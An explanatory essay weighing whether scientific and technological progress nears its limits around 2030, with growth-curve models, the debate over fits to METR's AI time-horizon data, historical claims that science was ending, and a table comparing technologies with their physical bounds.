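# Is scientific and technological progress near its limits by about 2030? The claims, the evidence, and what a limit would mean for AI-driven change

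## What is claimed about 2030, and what "limit" can mean

Economists, physicists and historians have long disagreed about whether scientific and technological progress can continue indefinitely. Some think the stock of possible discoveries is finite and people will one day use it up. Others think each discovery makes more possible, or that the stock is too large for its end to matter in practice. The disagreement matters for forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), because AI systems now do a growing share of research. They could speed up progress for a long time if much remains to be discovered, but would mostly bring the end sooner if little does. A few writers have predicted when that end will come, and some of their dates fall around 2030.

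### The End State 2030 essay

The boldest claim that gives a date appears in *End State 2030*, a web essay first drafted in October 2023 and updated in January 2025. It predicts that all significant technology will exist by 2030 and that invention will end entirely by 2040, though people and firms will continue to adopt what already exists. The essay is one person's view, not a research finding.

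The author argues that invention has to stop at some point because the number of possible technologies is finite, and adds that there are few methods of manufacturing. The author also claims that the components of computer chips are approaching the size of atoms, that products are reaching the point where they serve their purpose so well that users cannot notice further improvement, and that no known application of technology lies beyond 2030. In the author's view, AI changes little because it arrives too late to invent much.

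A finite stock of possible inventions may still be enormous, so finiteness alone doesn't imply a limit by 2030. That date has to come from the premises about chips, products and known applications. The view that AI will arrive too late rests on the same premises, because a machine that becomes a capable inventor in 2030 is late only if little remains to invent by then.

Rosenbauer (2026), in *Post-Scarcity Leads to Technological Stagnation*, defends the premise about known applications, which may look the weakest of these. He argues that computing already suffers from a shortage of ideas for using it. A machine from thirty years ago, with a millionth of the computing power, could do almost everything a text editor does today just as well. If nobody can name a use for better hardware, nobody will pay to develop it. But Rosenbauer's own history contains the main objection, which is that a list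 of known applications from 1999 would have missed much of what graphics chips went on to do. That year Nvidia marketed the GeForce 256, a chip for video games, as the world's first graphics processor. Within a few years scientists were running protein-folding simulations on such chips at least twenty times faster than before, and machine learning came to depend on them too.

On the social network X, the futurist David Patterson posts predictions for 2030 similar to the essay's, including that technology will reach an optimal end state. A blogger who follows Patterson replied in *No Utopia by 2030* (2026) that this assumes people have exhausted all possible knowledge, when new sciences could still emerge. The reply is fair, but it rests on expectation, as the prediction does, and neither side offers a measurement.

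More scholarly forecasts give roughly the same date as the essay, but they concern different things. The physicist Jonathan Huebner forecast that innovation is approaching an economic limit. Theodore Modis and Andrey Korotayev used lists of historical milestones to forecast a turning point at which the long acceleration of history gives way to slowing. Other researchers forecast that AI will run short of the computing power, electricity or data it needs to keep improving.

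### Four kinds of limit

A *physical limit* is a bound set by the laws of physics, which rule out a perpetual motion machine, for example. An *economic limit* is the point beyond which further advances are possible but not worth their cost. A *functional limit* is the point at which a product serves its purpose so well that users cannot notice further improvement, as with a phone screen whose pixels are too small for the eye to distinguish. An *input limit* is a shortage of something progress requires, such as researchers, money, computing power, electricity or data. It can constrain progress even when much is left to discover.

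The chip industry offers an example of each. On the physical side, *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that the standard type of chip has room for a further 50- to 1,000-fold gain in energy efficiency. That bound applies only to this type of chip, not to computing in general. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, the familiar trends in chip density and efficiency are slowing, while the physical limits on computation remain very far away.

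Costs could stop the industry much sooner. Manufacturers print circuits on silicon by shining light through a set of patterned masks. Rosenbauer puts the price of a set at $1 million for the 28-nanometre generation of chips, $10 million for 7 nanometres and $40 million for 3 nanometres. Factory costs have also risen, from a few billion dollars ten years ago to hundreds of billions for a modern campus, while the number of firms at the leading edge has fallen from dozens to two or three. If both trends continued for another decade, a factory would cost trillions and no company could build one. The factory figures exaggerate the rise because they compare single plants with whole campuses, but it is clear enough that costs are increasing.

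*Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)*, a blog post on the same industry, reaches a similar conclusion but puts the limit about two decades later than Rosenbauer's extrapolation. It argues that engineers try many methods, converge on the cheapest good one and then move on to other problems. For example, the industry has already twice considered and rejected printing chips with X-rays. Building chips atom by atom might make them better, according to the post, but not cheaper. The real cost of useful computing should therefore flatten in perhaps 30 years, which would be an economic limit in the 2050s.

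Video games illustrate the functional limit. Consumer hardware can now trace rays of light to produce near-photographic images, and Rosenbauer sees no obvious way for games to drive further demand for computing; studios struggle more with artists' wages. Demand for the same kind of processor has still soared because AI developers want it, but they face an input limit in the supply of electricity. *Media Monitor* relays that six of the largest data-centre operators are on track to spend more than $700 billion this year and are adding capacity faster than the grid can supply power.

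Evidence for one kind of limit is therefore not evidence for another. The price of a mask does not show how small a working transistor can be. A screen that satisfies every viewer may still be far from the best that physics allows, and a shortage of electricity does not mean that researchers have run out of ideas. The limits also have different remedies. Cheaper methods move an economic limit, new uses move a functional one, and power stations or training programmes relieve a shortage of inputs. A physical limit would move only if known physics were wrong. Writers often do not separate these kinds of limit. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, describes the era of steadily denser chips as reaching its "physical and economic boundaries", but adds that it could be decades before the underlying technologies run out of room for improvement.

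*End State 2030* draws a conclusion about all technology from a physical argument about chips and a functional argument about products. That conclusion follows only if medicine, energy, materials and every other field also reach their own limits at about the same date. If progress in those fields depends on better chips, a halt in chip progress could plausibly slow them all. But this does not show that invention would end, since existing chips would remain available for new work.

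### Slowdown, rising cost and ceiling

Three further ideas are easy to confuse. A *slowdown* means progress is slower than it was. *Rising effort per discovery* means each advance takes more research than the one before. A *ceiling* is the highest level that a technology, or technology as a whole, could reach.

Research can become more expensive without progress slowing. Suppose a technology improves by 2% a year while the number of researchers working on it doubles. Each researcher contributes half as much, but users see the same improvement. This can continue as long as someone supplies the extra researchers. Progress can also slow without research becoming more expensive, as when a government halves a research budget even though discoveries are as easy to make as before.

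A slowdown also doesn't imply a ceiling. A technology that starts at a level of 100 and gains 2 points every year grows by 2% at first, 1% after fifty years and about 0.3% after 283 years. If the gains continue indefinitely, the growth rate keeps falling towards zero, but the technology eventually passes any given level. An observer who sees only the falling percentage could easily conclude that progress is about to stop.

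### Three growth curves

Most forecasts in this field use one of three curves. In the formulas below, T is the level of technology and t is time.

*Exponential growth* is growth by the same percentage in every period:

T(t) = T₀ × e^(g·t)

T₀ is the starting level and g is the growth rate. At 2% a year, the level doubles about every 35 years, and the formula has no ceiling.

A *logistic curve* is S-shaped. It starts out almost exponential, is steepest halfway and flattens towards a ceiling K:

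T(t) = K / (1 + e^(−g·(t − m)))

Here m is the date when the level reaches half the ceiling. It is also the curve's *inflection point*, when change stops speeding up and starts slowing down. The percentage growth rate is g × (1 − T/K), the basic rate multiplied by the unused share of the ceiling. With a basic rate of 2% a year, a technology at a tenth of its ceiling grows by 2% × 0.9, or 1.8% a year, and one at 85% of its ceiling grows by 2% × 0.15, or 0.3% a year.

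| Level, as a share of the ceiling | Growth per year | Yearly gain, as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.98% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 0.18% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 0.50% |
| 85% | 0.3% | 0.26% |
| 99% | 0.02% | 0.02% |

The percentage growth rate falls from the start, while the yearly gain rises until the halfway point. Two people looking at the same history can therefore disagree about whether progress is slowing, because one measures percentages and the other counts advances. The table also shows that a technology at 85% of its ceiling still gains more each year than it did at 10%.

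A logistic curve approaches its ceiling but never reaches it. At a basic rate of 2% a year, the climb from 85% to 99% of the ceiling takes about 143 years. Completing that climb in ten years, the interval between the essay's two dates, would require a basic rate of about 29% a year. Invention could effectively end within a decade only if the process were very fast or followed a different curve.

*Hyperbolic growth* is growth whose percentage rate itself keeps rising, so that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date, t*:

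T(t) = C / (t* − t)

C is a constant, t* is the date when the quantity would become infinite, and the growth rate is 1 / (t* − t). If growth is 2% today, t* is 50 years away. The rate reaches 4% after 25 years and 10% after 40. Since no real quantity becomes infinite, a process that follows this curve must leave it before t*. The formula does not show whether the process then levels off, collapses or continues with ordinary exponential growth.

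### Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

When a technology is far below its ceiling, the fraction T/K is close to zero and the logistic growth rate is close to g, so the ceiling has almost no effect on the data. Suppose two technologies both start at a level of 1 with a basic rate of 2%, one with a ceiling of 100 and the other with a ceiling of 10,000. After fifty years the first stands at 2.67 and the second at 2.72, a gap of less than 2%. Forecasters also have to estimate the basic rate from the same data, and raising the first technology's rate to 2.035% closes even that gap, so fifty years of observations would fit either ceiling.

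A recent dispute about AI shows the difficulty in practice. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures their *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs to do the software tasks that a system completes half the time. METR's original analysis found that the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to the results for 15 leading models and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the fit implied that the horizon would never much exceed twice its mid-2025 value.

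Part of the disagreement came from how each group fitted its curve. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a doubling from one minute to two the same weight as a doubling from one hour to two. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself, so the latest and longest values dominated the result. They acknowledged that this made the comparison of errors unfair. They also wrote that data alone cannot rule out either curve, and presented their own as a plausible alternative, not a forecast.

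A separate reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, tried four curves on METR's data: an exponential, two that grow faster than exponentially, and one with a ceiling. All four fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts. On the exponential curve, AI systems reach a time horizon of one month in about September 2028. One of the faster curves gives November 2027, and the curve with a ceiling almost never reaches one month. The reanalysis also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, but the data barely moved the estimate of that date from the starting assumptions. Early data are therefore no better for estimating such a date than for estimating a ceiling.

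New models soon exceeded the plateau predicted by the logistic fit, so any ceiling must be higher. Scott Alexander (2026) notes in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* that the next model released after the analysis scored above that plateau. FAI, a US think tank, writes in *Empiricists vs extrapolators* that new releases from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the paper with the logistic fit on the day it appeared. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reproduced METR's chart with models up to May 2026 and still found exponential growth. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported from tests of public models that the capabilities relevant to AI research and development were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

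The unit of measurement also affects the shape of the curve. A test score capped at 100% must eventually flatten even if the system keeps improving, which is one reason METR chose a measure with no upper bound, the time horizon. However, Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI systems. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

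Ge and colleagues also modelled the capability of technology as a whole, treating it as the product of several components that each follow their own logistic curve and take off one after another. They proved that the product grows roughly exponentially until the final component passes its inflection point, and then levels off. In this model, growth lasts as long as new components keep arriving. The flattening of one technology, even a central one, doesn't show whether another is about to take over.

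A commenter on *All exponentials are eventually s curves*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, asks anyone who predicts a levelling-off to state its midpoint and maximum, with error bars. Those figures cannot be worked out from the curve alone. Alexander gives the example of an epidemic, where forecasters can estimate when cases will level off if they know how fast the disease spreads and how many people can catch it. Ge and colleagues take the opposite side of the dispute but agree that only knowledge of the field can settle whether another breakthrough is coming. For technology as a whole, the stock of things left to discover corresponds to the number of people who can catch the disease.

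## Arguments from theory that discovery must end, or cannot

Several scientists and philosophers have tried to settle by argument how much is left to discover. Those who expect discovery to end mostly say that nature has few basic laws and that people have already found the important ones.

### The case for an end

The molecular biologist Gunther Stent predicted in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969) that progress would reach its upper limit within a few decades. According to the paired reviews by Dickerson and Delbruck, he thought that chemistry and biology had a finite subject matter and would soon have no deep problems left. He considered physics and mathematics open-ended, but he thought that physics experiments were becoming too expensive and the aims of physics less clear, and that evolution may not have equipped the human brain for the mathematics of the future. He also argued that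 people strive to control nature when they feel insecure, so a society that has conquered hunger, cold and disease will raise children with less drive to discover.

Richard Dickerson, a chemist, objected that Stent was inconsistent in claiming that biology was at a dead end because its subject is finite, and physics because its subject is infinite. Stent could answer that a field may stop for lack of anything to find or for lack of money. But then his argument about physics describes an economic limit, with plenty left to discover. Dickerson also doubted that people stop striving once their needs are met. When farming freed people from the daily hunt, most of them didn't become idle, and the surplus supported crafts, writing and cities.

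The geneticist Bentley Glass made a similar case in December 1970, in his address as president of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Because all species share a genetic code, a cell structure and a basic way of using energy, Glass concluded that the laws of life are finite in number and that biologists already understood most of them (passages reproduced in Today in Science History's *H. Bentley Glass Quotes*). *Time* reported his claim that his generation had discovered these laws "for all time to come". He compared scientists to explorers who have mapped a continent's main mountains and rivers and have only details to fill in. He thought progress would probably halt within a generation or two. Yet in January 1970 the *New York Times* had quoted him as expecting the coming decade to bring discoveries about memory, behaviour and ageing at least as fundamental as those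 of the recent past.

Glass also argued that chemistry will be complete once chemists know the properties of the hundred or so elements, "singly and in combination". Most of that work is on the combinations. There are about 75 million ways to choose five different elements out of 100, and the atoms in each set can be combined in different proportions and arrangements. Proteins are chains of 20 kinds of amino acid, and a chain of only 100 amino acids can have about 10¹³⁰ different sequences. A short list of parts and rules can therefore leave far more to study than anyone could work through.

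The best-known version of the argument is *The End of Science* (1996) by the journalist John Horgan, which he summarised in *Why I Think Science Is Ending* (1997). His claim is mainly about pure science, which seeks understanding rather than useful results. Horgan thinks that scientists' map of reality, from quarks to galaxies, and their history of it, from the big bang to human beings, are essentially true. He therefore sees past success as the greatest obstacle to further discovery, since nobody can discover evolution or quantum mechanics again. He argues that only details remain, along with questions that no observation can answer, such as what came before the big bang. He calls theories about such questions *ironic science*, meaning speculation that never converges on the truth. His main example is string theory, which traces all matter to string-like particles so small that probing them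 directly would take a particle accelerator 1,000 light years around.

Horgan considers a theory more fundamental the more of space and time it covers. By that standard, a major discovery soon challenged his thesis. In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which suggests that an unknown form of energy fills all of space. A defender could reply that this is an unexplained observation, and that no new theory as deep as quantum mechanics has followed it. Horgan also won a $1,000 bet, made in 2002, that nobody would receive a Nobel Prize for a unified theory of physics by 2020.

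A 2018 post on the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder's blog Backreaction separates the book's claim that people have discovered everything discoverable from its claim that human minds can go no further. A lack of sufficiently able minds would be an input limit, which machines might relieve. Noah Smith makes a similar argument in *A golden age of science is coming* (2026), saying that AI can do things that human researchers cannot, even in groups.

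Horgan's later writing relies more and more on human failings. In *My Doubts about The End of Science* (2023), he retracted his statement that particle physics rests on a firm foundation and described physics as "ripe for revolution". If so, our basic understanding of physics is still incomplete. But in *Epstein and The End of "Pure" Science* (2026), he wrote that *The End of Science* had not been gloomy enough, citing hype, unreliable papers and funding cuts, and doubted that AI would bring genuine breakthroughs. *Seven Limits of Knowledge* (2026) includes self-deception, inattention and public indifference to knowledge for its own sake among its limits. These problems might well stop people from making discoveries, but they aren't evidence that few discoveries remain.

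Even the original thesis barely addresses invention. Horgan conceded in 1997 that applied science "obviously has much further to go", although he thought its limits were coming into sight. His examples were fusion power, ageing and cancer, whose overall death rate had stayed roughly flat for fifty years. Commercial fusion power still does not exist, but the US death rate from cancer has fallen by about a third since 1991.

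### Endless discovery at rising cost

In *Technological Escalation and the Exploration Model of Natural Science* (1996), the philosopher Nicholas Rescher describes science as exploring a space of physical conditions, such as temperature, pressure and particle energy. People began near the conditions in which they evolved, where their unaided senses were enough. Each new generation of instruments reaches more extreme conditions and reveals new phenomena. Once researchers have made the major discoveries within reach of one generation, they need the next, which costs more. Rescher calls this an "arms race against nature". He sees no intrinsic limit to significant discovery, and rejects the comparison of science to mapping a continent.

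In his earlier book *Scientific Progress* (1978) he put the rising cost into a formula, a law of logarithmic returns:

F = k × log₁₀(E)

F is the number of first-rate findings so far, E is the total research effort so far, and k is the number of first-rate findings added each time total effort grows tenfold. Suppose k is 1. If a field spends the same amount every year and makes a first-rate finding in year 10, the next comes in year 100 and the one after that in year 1,000. If total effort instead grows by 10% a year, roughly the rate at which US research spending grew after the Second World War, it rises tenfold and brings a first-rate finding every 24 years. No economy can keep up that growth forever, so findings must eventually become rarer, though the formula sets no upper limit on their total number.

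Owen Cotton-Barratt, who has examined the same relationship, treats it as a good first approximation and a "law" only in the sense that Moore's law is one. *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* tested it on publication data for 19th-century mathematics and physics, and confirmed it except in the early phases of each discipline. This supports the claim that costs rise, but Rescher's claim that discoveries never run out has a weaker basis, because he assumes that significant phenomena are as common in remote conditions as in familiar ones. He also accepts that physics limits exploration. For example, nothing can be colder than absolute zero, and each step towards it is harder than the last. If discoveries never run out but become unaffordable, the effect on a physicist who needs Horgan's accelerator would be much the same as if they had run out.

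*It seems hard to avoid scientific stagnation* gives a different reason why discovery takes increasing effort. Science is cumulative, so researchers have more to learn before they can add anything, and unless research capacity grows faster than this burden, they eventually spend nearly all their effort learning. The argument's weak point is its assumption that the burden must keep growing. Better theories often replace a lot of older material, and an astronomer today doesn't need to master Ptolemy's system of circles.

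### Arguments that discovery cannot end

The physicist David Deutsch makes the most ambitious case against any limit in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He holds that science advances by guessing explanations and criticising them, and that good explanations are hard to vary, meaning that changing any part spoils their account of the facts. His central argument is that someone with the right knowledge can bring about any physical change that no law of nature forbids. If something else always prevented a change, that would itself be a regularity in nature, and so a law. Deutsch also argues that human brains do not limit what we can discover. A general-purpose computer can run any program if it has enough time and memory, and he thinks people aided by computers can likewise understand anything that is understandable.

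The argument doesn't limit how much a discovery might cost or how long it might take. No known law forbids an accelerator 1,000 light years around, but nobody will build one soon. The argument also allows for limits on particular technologies, since physical laws still apply to them. Deutsch expects each solution to raise new and better problems. Horgan agrees that answers always raise questions, but thinks that most of the answerable ones are about details, such as exactly when human ancestors began to walk upright. Neither can prove his view, because both depend on the quality of questions that nobody has asked yet.

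Both sides cite a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Stent took it to show that mathematics is open-ended, while Horgan, in Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?*, counts it among the great insights that limit knowledge. The theorem is about axioms, the starting assumptions of mathematical proofs. In its modern form, it applies to any set of axioms that is consistent (it never proves both a statement and its opposite), that a computer program can list, and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic with whole numbers. Every such set leaves some statement of arithmetic that it can neither prove nor disprove. Mathematicians can add that statement as a new axiom, but the larger set leaves another statement unsettled, and so on without end.

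No single list of axioms can therefore settle all of arithmetic, but the questions left unsettled may not matter. Gödel constructed his example for the proof. There are more natural examples, such as a statement about patterns in finite sets that Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington found in 1977. The standard axioms of arithmetic cannot prove it, but stronger axioms can. Many famous problems, however, stay open only because nobody has found a proof, as was true of the old conjectures that AI systems proved in 2026. Even without the theorem, arithmetic has endless truths, since the series 1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 1 = 3 and so on never stops. The theorem also doesn't determine how many laws of physics there are.

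### Combining old ideas

Many inventions combine existing things. The printing press joined movable type, paper, ink and a wine press. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, built a model of economic growth on this observation and concluded that growth is ultimately limited less by our ability to produce new ideas than by our ability to process an abundance of them.

A thousand ideas give 499,500 possible pairs (1,000 × 999 / 2) and more than 166 million possible groups of three. The value of the pairs depends on what share of them is useful. Suppose researchers test every pair, add the useful ones to the stock of ideas, and then test all the new pairs this makes possible.

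| Share of pairs that are useful | Useful ideas from the first 499,500 pairs | Useful ideas from the next round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 999 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 50 | About 5 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.5 on average | Almost none |

Each new idea can pair with about 1,000 existing ones, so the process sustains itself only if more than about 1 in 1,000 pairs yields a useful idea. Each useful idea then leads on average to more than one other. Below that share, the process dies out. A research community that tests 1,000 pairs a year needs about 500 years for the first round, and one that tests 100,000 needs five. Faster testing finds the useful ideas sooner but does not increase the share of pairs that yield them.

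Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, recounts that the economist George Akerlof once responded to such calculations by asking whether most combinations aren't "like chicken ice cream". Jones's model allows for this by giving each combination a random quality and assuming that people use only the best one found so far. After K trials, the chance that the next trial beats the best is about 1 in K, just as the chance of a record temperature falls as the weather records grow longer. The size of the improvement depends on how common very good combinations are.

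If high-quality recipes are fairly common, quality can grow exponentially as long as the number of trials does. If they are very rare, quality rises only with the logarithm of the number of trials, so exponential growth in quality requires the trials to multiply far faster. Jones shows that combining ingredients can supply enough trials. N ingredients allow 2ᴺ possible recipes, so adding just 20 ingredients multiplies the number by about a million. If N grows exponentially and researchers evaluate every recipe, which would take a great deal of testing, quality grows exponentially too. Jones cites the rising numbers of patents and publications as support, though both can rise for reasons unrelated to useful ideas.

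The same mathematics covers the case in which quality has a maximum. Progress then slows as it nears that maximum, however many combinations remain untried. Improvement can therefore end even if the number of possible inventions is astronomical.

### Earlier announcements that science was complete

In 1781 the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange wrote to a colleague that the mine of mathematics was already very deep, and that people would have to abandon it sooner or later unless they found new veins. Mathematicians found many in the following century. The physicist Albert Michelson made the best-known claim of this kind in 1894, at the dedication of a laboratory in Chicago. He thought it probable that physicists had firmly established most of the great underlying principles, and that further progress would come chiefly from applying them and measuring more exactly, though he added that it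 is never safe to say the future holds no marvels. Researchers discovered X-rays in 1895 and radioactivity in 1896, and quantum theory and relativity followed by 1905.

Some of the stories about such announcements are false. Horgan points out that no US patent commissioner resigned because he thought everything had been invented. The remark that physics had nothing new left to discover, often attributed to Lord Kelvin, has no known source. Horgan also denies that physicists of the 1890s thought they knew everything, since they were still arguing about whether atoms exist. That is fair to the profession as a whole, although Michelson came close to that view.

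A later case comes from Stent's own field, molecular biology. In an interview for Web of Stories, an archive of recorded recollections, a molecular biologist recalls that researchers in the 1960s believed the field's problems were solved in outline and the rest was routine. The routine work then led to important problems that nobody had foreseen. The biologist Jacques Monod thought genetic engineering would never happen because genes are too small to manipulate, but researchers were splicing them by the early 1970s.

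Physicists have also expected to complete their field but have not done so. In 1980 Stephen Hawking suggested that they might have a complete theory by the end of the century. Scientific American's *Facing the End of Science* quotes his closing thought that the end might be in sight for theoretical physicists, if not for theoretical physics, because computers could take over the work.

These errors are a reason to have less confidence in the next announcement, since able people who knew their fields well misjudged what was left to discover. But they can't refute it, because if science does have an end, every announcement before that end will be wrong. We should therefore expect a run of failures whether or not an end exists. Horgan adds that a few centuries of rapid discovery are a poor basis for predicting that it will last forever. Discovery has stalled for long periods before. Gwern, in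 *Scientific stagnation*, gives the examples of geometry and astronomy between the first century BC and the Renaissance, although this omits advances by medieval Islamic astronomers.

Some claims of completeness have also been right. Euclid's *Elements* contains a proof that there are exactly five regular solids, and geographers have found every inhabited continent. In each case people could check every possibility. Nobody has done that for the laws of nature, let alone for technology.

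### Counting what is left

*End State 2030* assumes that the number of possible technologies is finite, and this premise is defensible. Known physics appears to allow only a finite number of distinguishable states in a region of limited size and energy, which would mean finitely many possible devices of any given size. But the number is enormous, since even written designs of a million characters, in an alphabet of 100 symbols, allow 10²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possibilities. Most of these would be nonsense, and nobody knows what share would be worth building.

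Supporters of an early end can reasonably argue that exponential growth would quickly exhaust even a very large number of possible discoveries. If the total number of discoveries grows by 10% a year and people have already made half of all possible discoveries, they will finish in about seven years. If they have made one in a thousand, they will need about 72 years, and if one in a million, about 145. Predicting a date therefore requires both a growth rate and an estimate of the share already found. Stent and Glass each expected an end within decades, but neither figure can be derived from the finiteness of nature's laws.

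The share of possible technologies that already exist is hard even to define, because it depends on how finely one divides them. A smartphone can count as one technology, as a combination of several, or as thousands of separate components and methods. Most possible technologies may already exist if they are grouped by broad purpose, such as moving people or preserving food, but people have tried almost none of the possible detailed designs.

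The unit of counting can also become obsolete. Dickerson imagines a Neolithic farm adviser who defines progress as the mastery of new species of plants and animals. After quick successes with grasses, beans, dogs, sheep and cattle, the adviser would have to report that progress had nearly stopped. The count would not include metallurgy or writing. Measuring one aspect of performance, such as the energy a chip uses per calculation, avoids having to divide technologies into units. Physics sometimes sets a limit on that performance, and engineers can compare their measurements with it.

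## How far existing technologies are from their physical limits

The table below compares the best results on eight performance measures with their theoretical bounds. The gap is the factor by which a measure could still improve, so a gap of 1 would mean the bound had been reached.

| Technology | Best value | Theoretical bound | Assumptions behind the bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon solar cell | 28.29% (2026) | 29.4% | One layer of silicon, ordinary sunlight | 1.04 |
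| Two-layer solar cell on silicon | 35.5% (2026) | 42–43% | Two ideal layers, ordinary sunlight | 1.2 |
| Multi-layer solar cell | 47.6%, with four layers (2022) | 84.5% | Fifty ideal layers, fully concentrated sunlight | 1.8 |
| White LED lamp | 303 lumens per watt (2014) | 250–370 lumens per watt | No electricity lost as heat; the range reflects what counts as white | At most 1.2 |
| Gas-fired power station | 64.2% | 85% | Ideal heat engine between 1,600 °C and 15 °C | 1.3 |
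| Battery | 604 watt-hours per kg (2025) | 3,505 watt-hours per kg | Lithium and oxygen only, with no casing or other parts | 5.8 |
| Spacing of transistor gates | 48 nanometres | 2.5–15 nanometres | Transistors five times as wide as the smallest possible gate | 3–19 |
| Energy per 4-bit operation | 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules (2026) | 1.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules | Five bits erased per operation at room temperature | 5 million |

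### Solar cells, lamps, turbines and batteries

A solar cell absorbs a photon, or particle of light, only if the photon carries enough energy to free an electron in the material. Weaker photons pass through, and stronger ones lose their surplus energy as heat. These and some smaller losses limit the efficiency of a single layer of silicon to 29.4%, according to *Silicon-based Multijunction Solar Cell Reaches Record Efficiency of 36.1 Percent*, from the German solar research institute Fraunhofer ISE. Bellini (2026), in *Longi sets 28.29% world record for single-junction silicon solar cell efficiency*, reported a cell whose 28.29% efficiency could rise by only about 4% of its current value before reaching that limit.

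Manufacturers get past this limit by adding a second layer, usually of a crystal called perovskite, which absorbs the more energetic light and lets the rest through to the silicon. The best efficiency for such a cell, achieved by the Chinese manufacturer LONGi, rose from 33.9% in November 2023 to 35.5% in July 2026 (Ojha, 2026, *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell*). LONGi (2026) puts the limit for these cells at up to 43%, while *Micro-crystal GaAs array sub-cells for Si tandem solar cells* (2025) gives 41.9%. LONGi also gives 33.7% as the limit for silicon alone, but that figure applies to an ideal single material, and using it would make silicon's remaining room for improvement look about five times larger than it is.

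Adding layers raises a solar cell's maximum possible efficiency further. *Transition Metal Dichalcogenides Multijunction Solar Cells Toward the Multicolor Limit* (2026) calculates that under fully concentrated sunlight the limit is about 40% for one layer, 70.7% for five and 84.5% for fifty. Fraunhofer ISE has reached 47.6% with four layers and sunlight concentrated 665 times. In practice, though, cells with more layers aren't always more efficient. The record for a three-layer cell of perovskite and silicon is 30.02%, according to Optics & Photonics News' *Record-Breaking Triple-Junction Solar Cells*, up from 13% for the first attempt in 2018 but still below the best two-layer cells.

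A technology that sets a laboratory record also needs a lot more work before it becomes a product. pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026) lists a perovskite cell at 28.0%, almost as efficient as silicon, but the cell covers only a twentieth of a square centimetre. A perovskite panel of 0.72 square metres reaches 19.3%, against 26.4% for the best large silicon panel. Price matters to buyers too. Solar panel prices fell by about 90% during the 2010s, while efficiency rose by only a few percentage points.

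Engineers rate lamps in lumens per watt, a unit that weights light by the eye's sensitivity to each colour. Pure green light could reach 683, but people generally want white light, for which the limit is between 250 and 370, depending on how strictly one defines white. The American manufacturer Cree reported 303 from a laboratory LED in 2014, so lighting has little room left to improve on this measure. An ordinary filament bulb gives about 15, and no tungsten filament could give much more than 50 without melting. A forecast based on tungsten's melting point would therefore have underestimated how efficient lamps could become.

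The most efficient gas-fired power stations use the hot exhaust of a gas turbine to drive a steam turbine as well. Siemens Energy reported an efficiency of 64.2% for its plant at Keadby in England. No engine that runs on heat can be more efficient than 1 − T_cold/T_hot, with temperatures in kelvin. For gas at 1,600 °C (1,873 K) and surroundings at 15 °C (288 K), this limit is 1 − 288/1,873, or 85%. No real plant could reach 85%, because the formula assumes that all the heat enters at the highest temperature and that the engine runs infinitely slowly. Fuel cells turn fuel into electricity without burning it, so this limit doesn't apply to them, although today's fuel cells are no more efficient than the best turbines.

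Batteries have more room to improve. The materials in the classic lithium-ion battery, graphite and lithium cobalt oxide, can store at most about 390 watt-hours per kilogram. In 2025 a team at Tianjin University reported 604 from a cell with lithium metal in place of graphite. Lithium reacting with oxygen could in principle give 3,505, but a working battery would fall far short of that because it also needs a casing, an electrolyte and current collectors. Lithium-metal cells also still tend to wear out quickly.

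### The energy cost of computing

The widest gap in the table is in computing. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At 300 K, about room temperature, E is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Before erasure the bit can be 0 or 1, and afterwards it can only be 0. Halving the number of possible states lowers the bit's entropy by k × ln 2. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total entropy to fall, so erasure must release enough heat to raise the entropy of the surroundings by at least as much. Experimenters have since come close to this minimum by erasing a bit stored in the position of a tiny bead held by laser light, as *Information Physics of Intelligence* (2025) recounts.

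For a current comparison, NVIDIA specifies that a 100-megawatt data centre filled with its Rubin processors performs 1.4 × 10²¹ 4-bit operations per second. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) notes that such figures describe the whole site, not a single processor. Since 100 megawatts is 10⁸ joules per second, each operation uses about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules.

An operation that takes in two 4-bit numbers and returns one discards at least four bits. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, counts eight bits for the same operation on 8-bit numbers in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), and rounds up to ten to allow for intermediate steps. The same allowance gives five bits for the 4-bit operation, and Landauer's bound for erasing five bits is 1.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. The data centre uses about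 five million times as much per operation, partly for memory, networking and cooling. A single logic gate typically uses about 100,000 times Landauer's bound, according to *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026).

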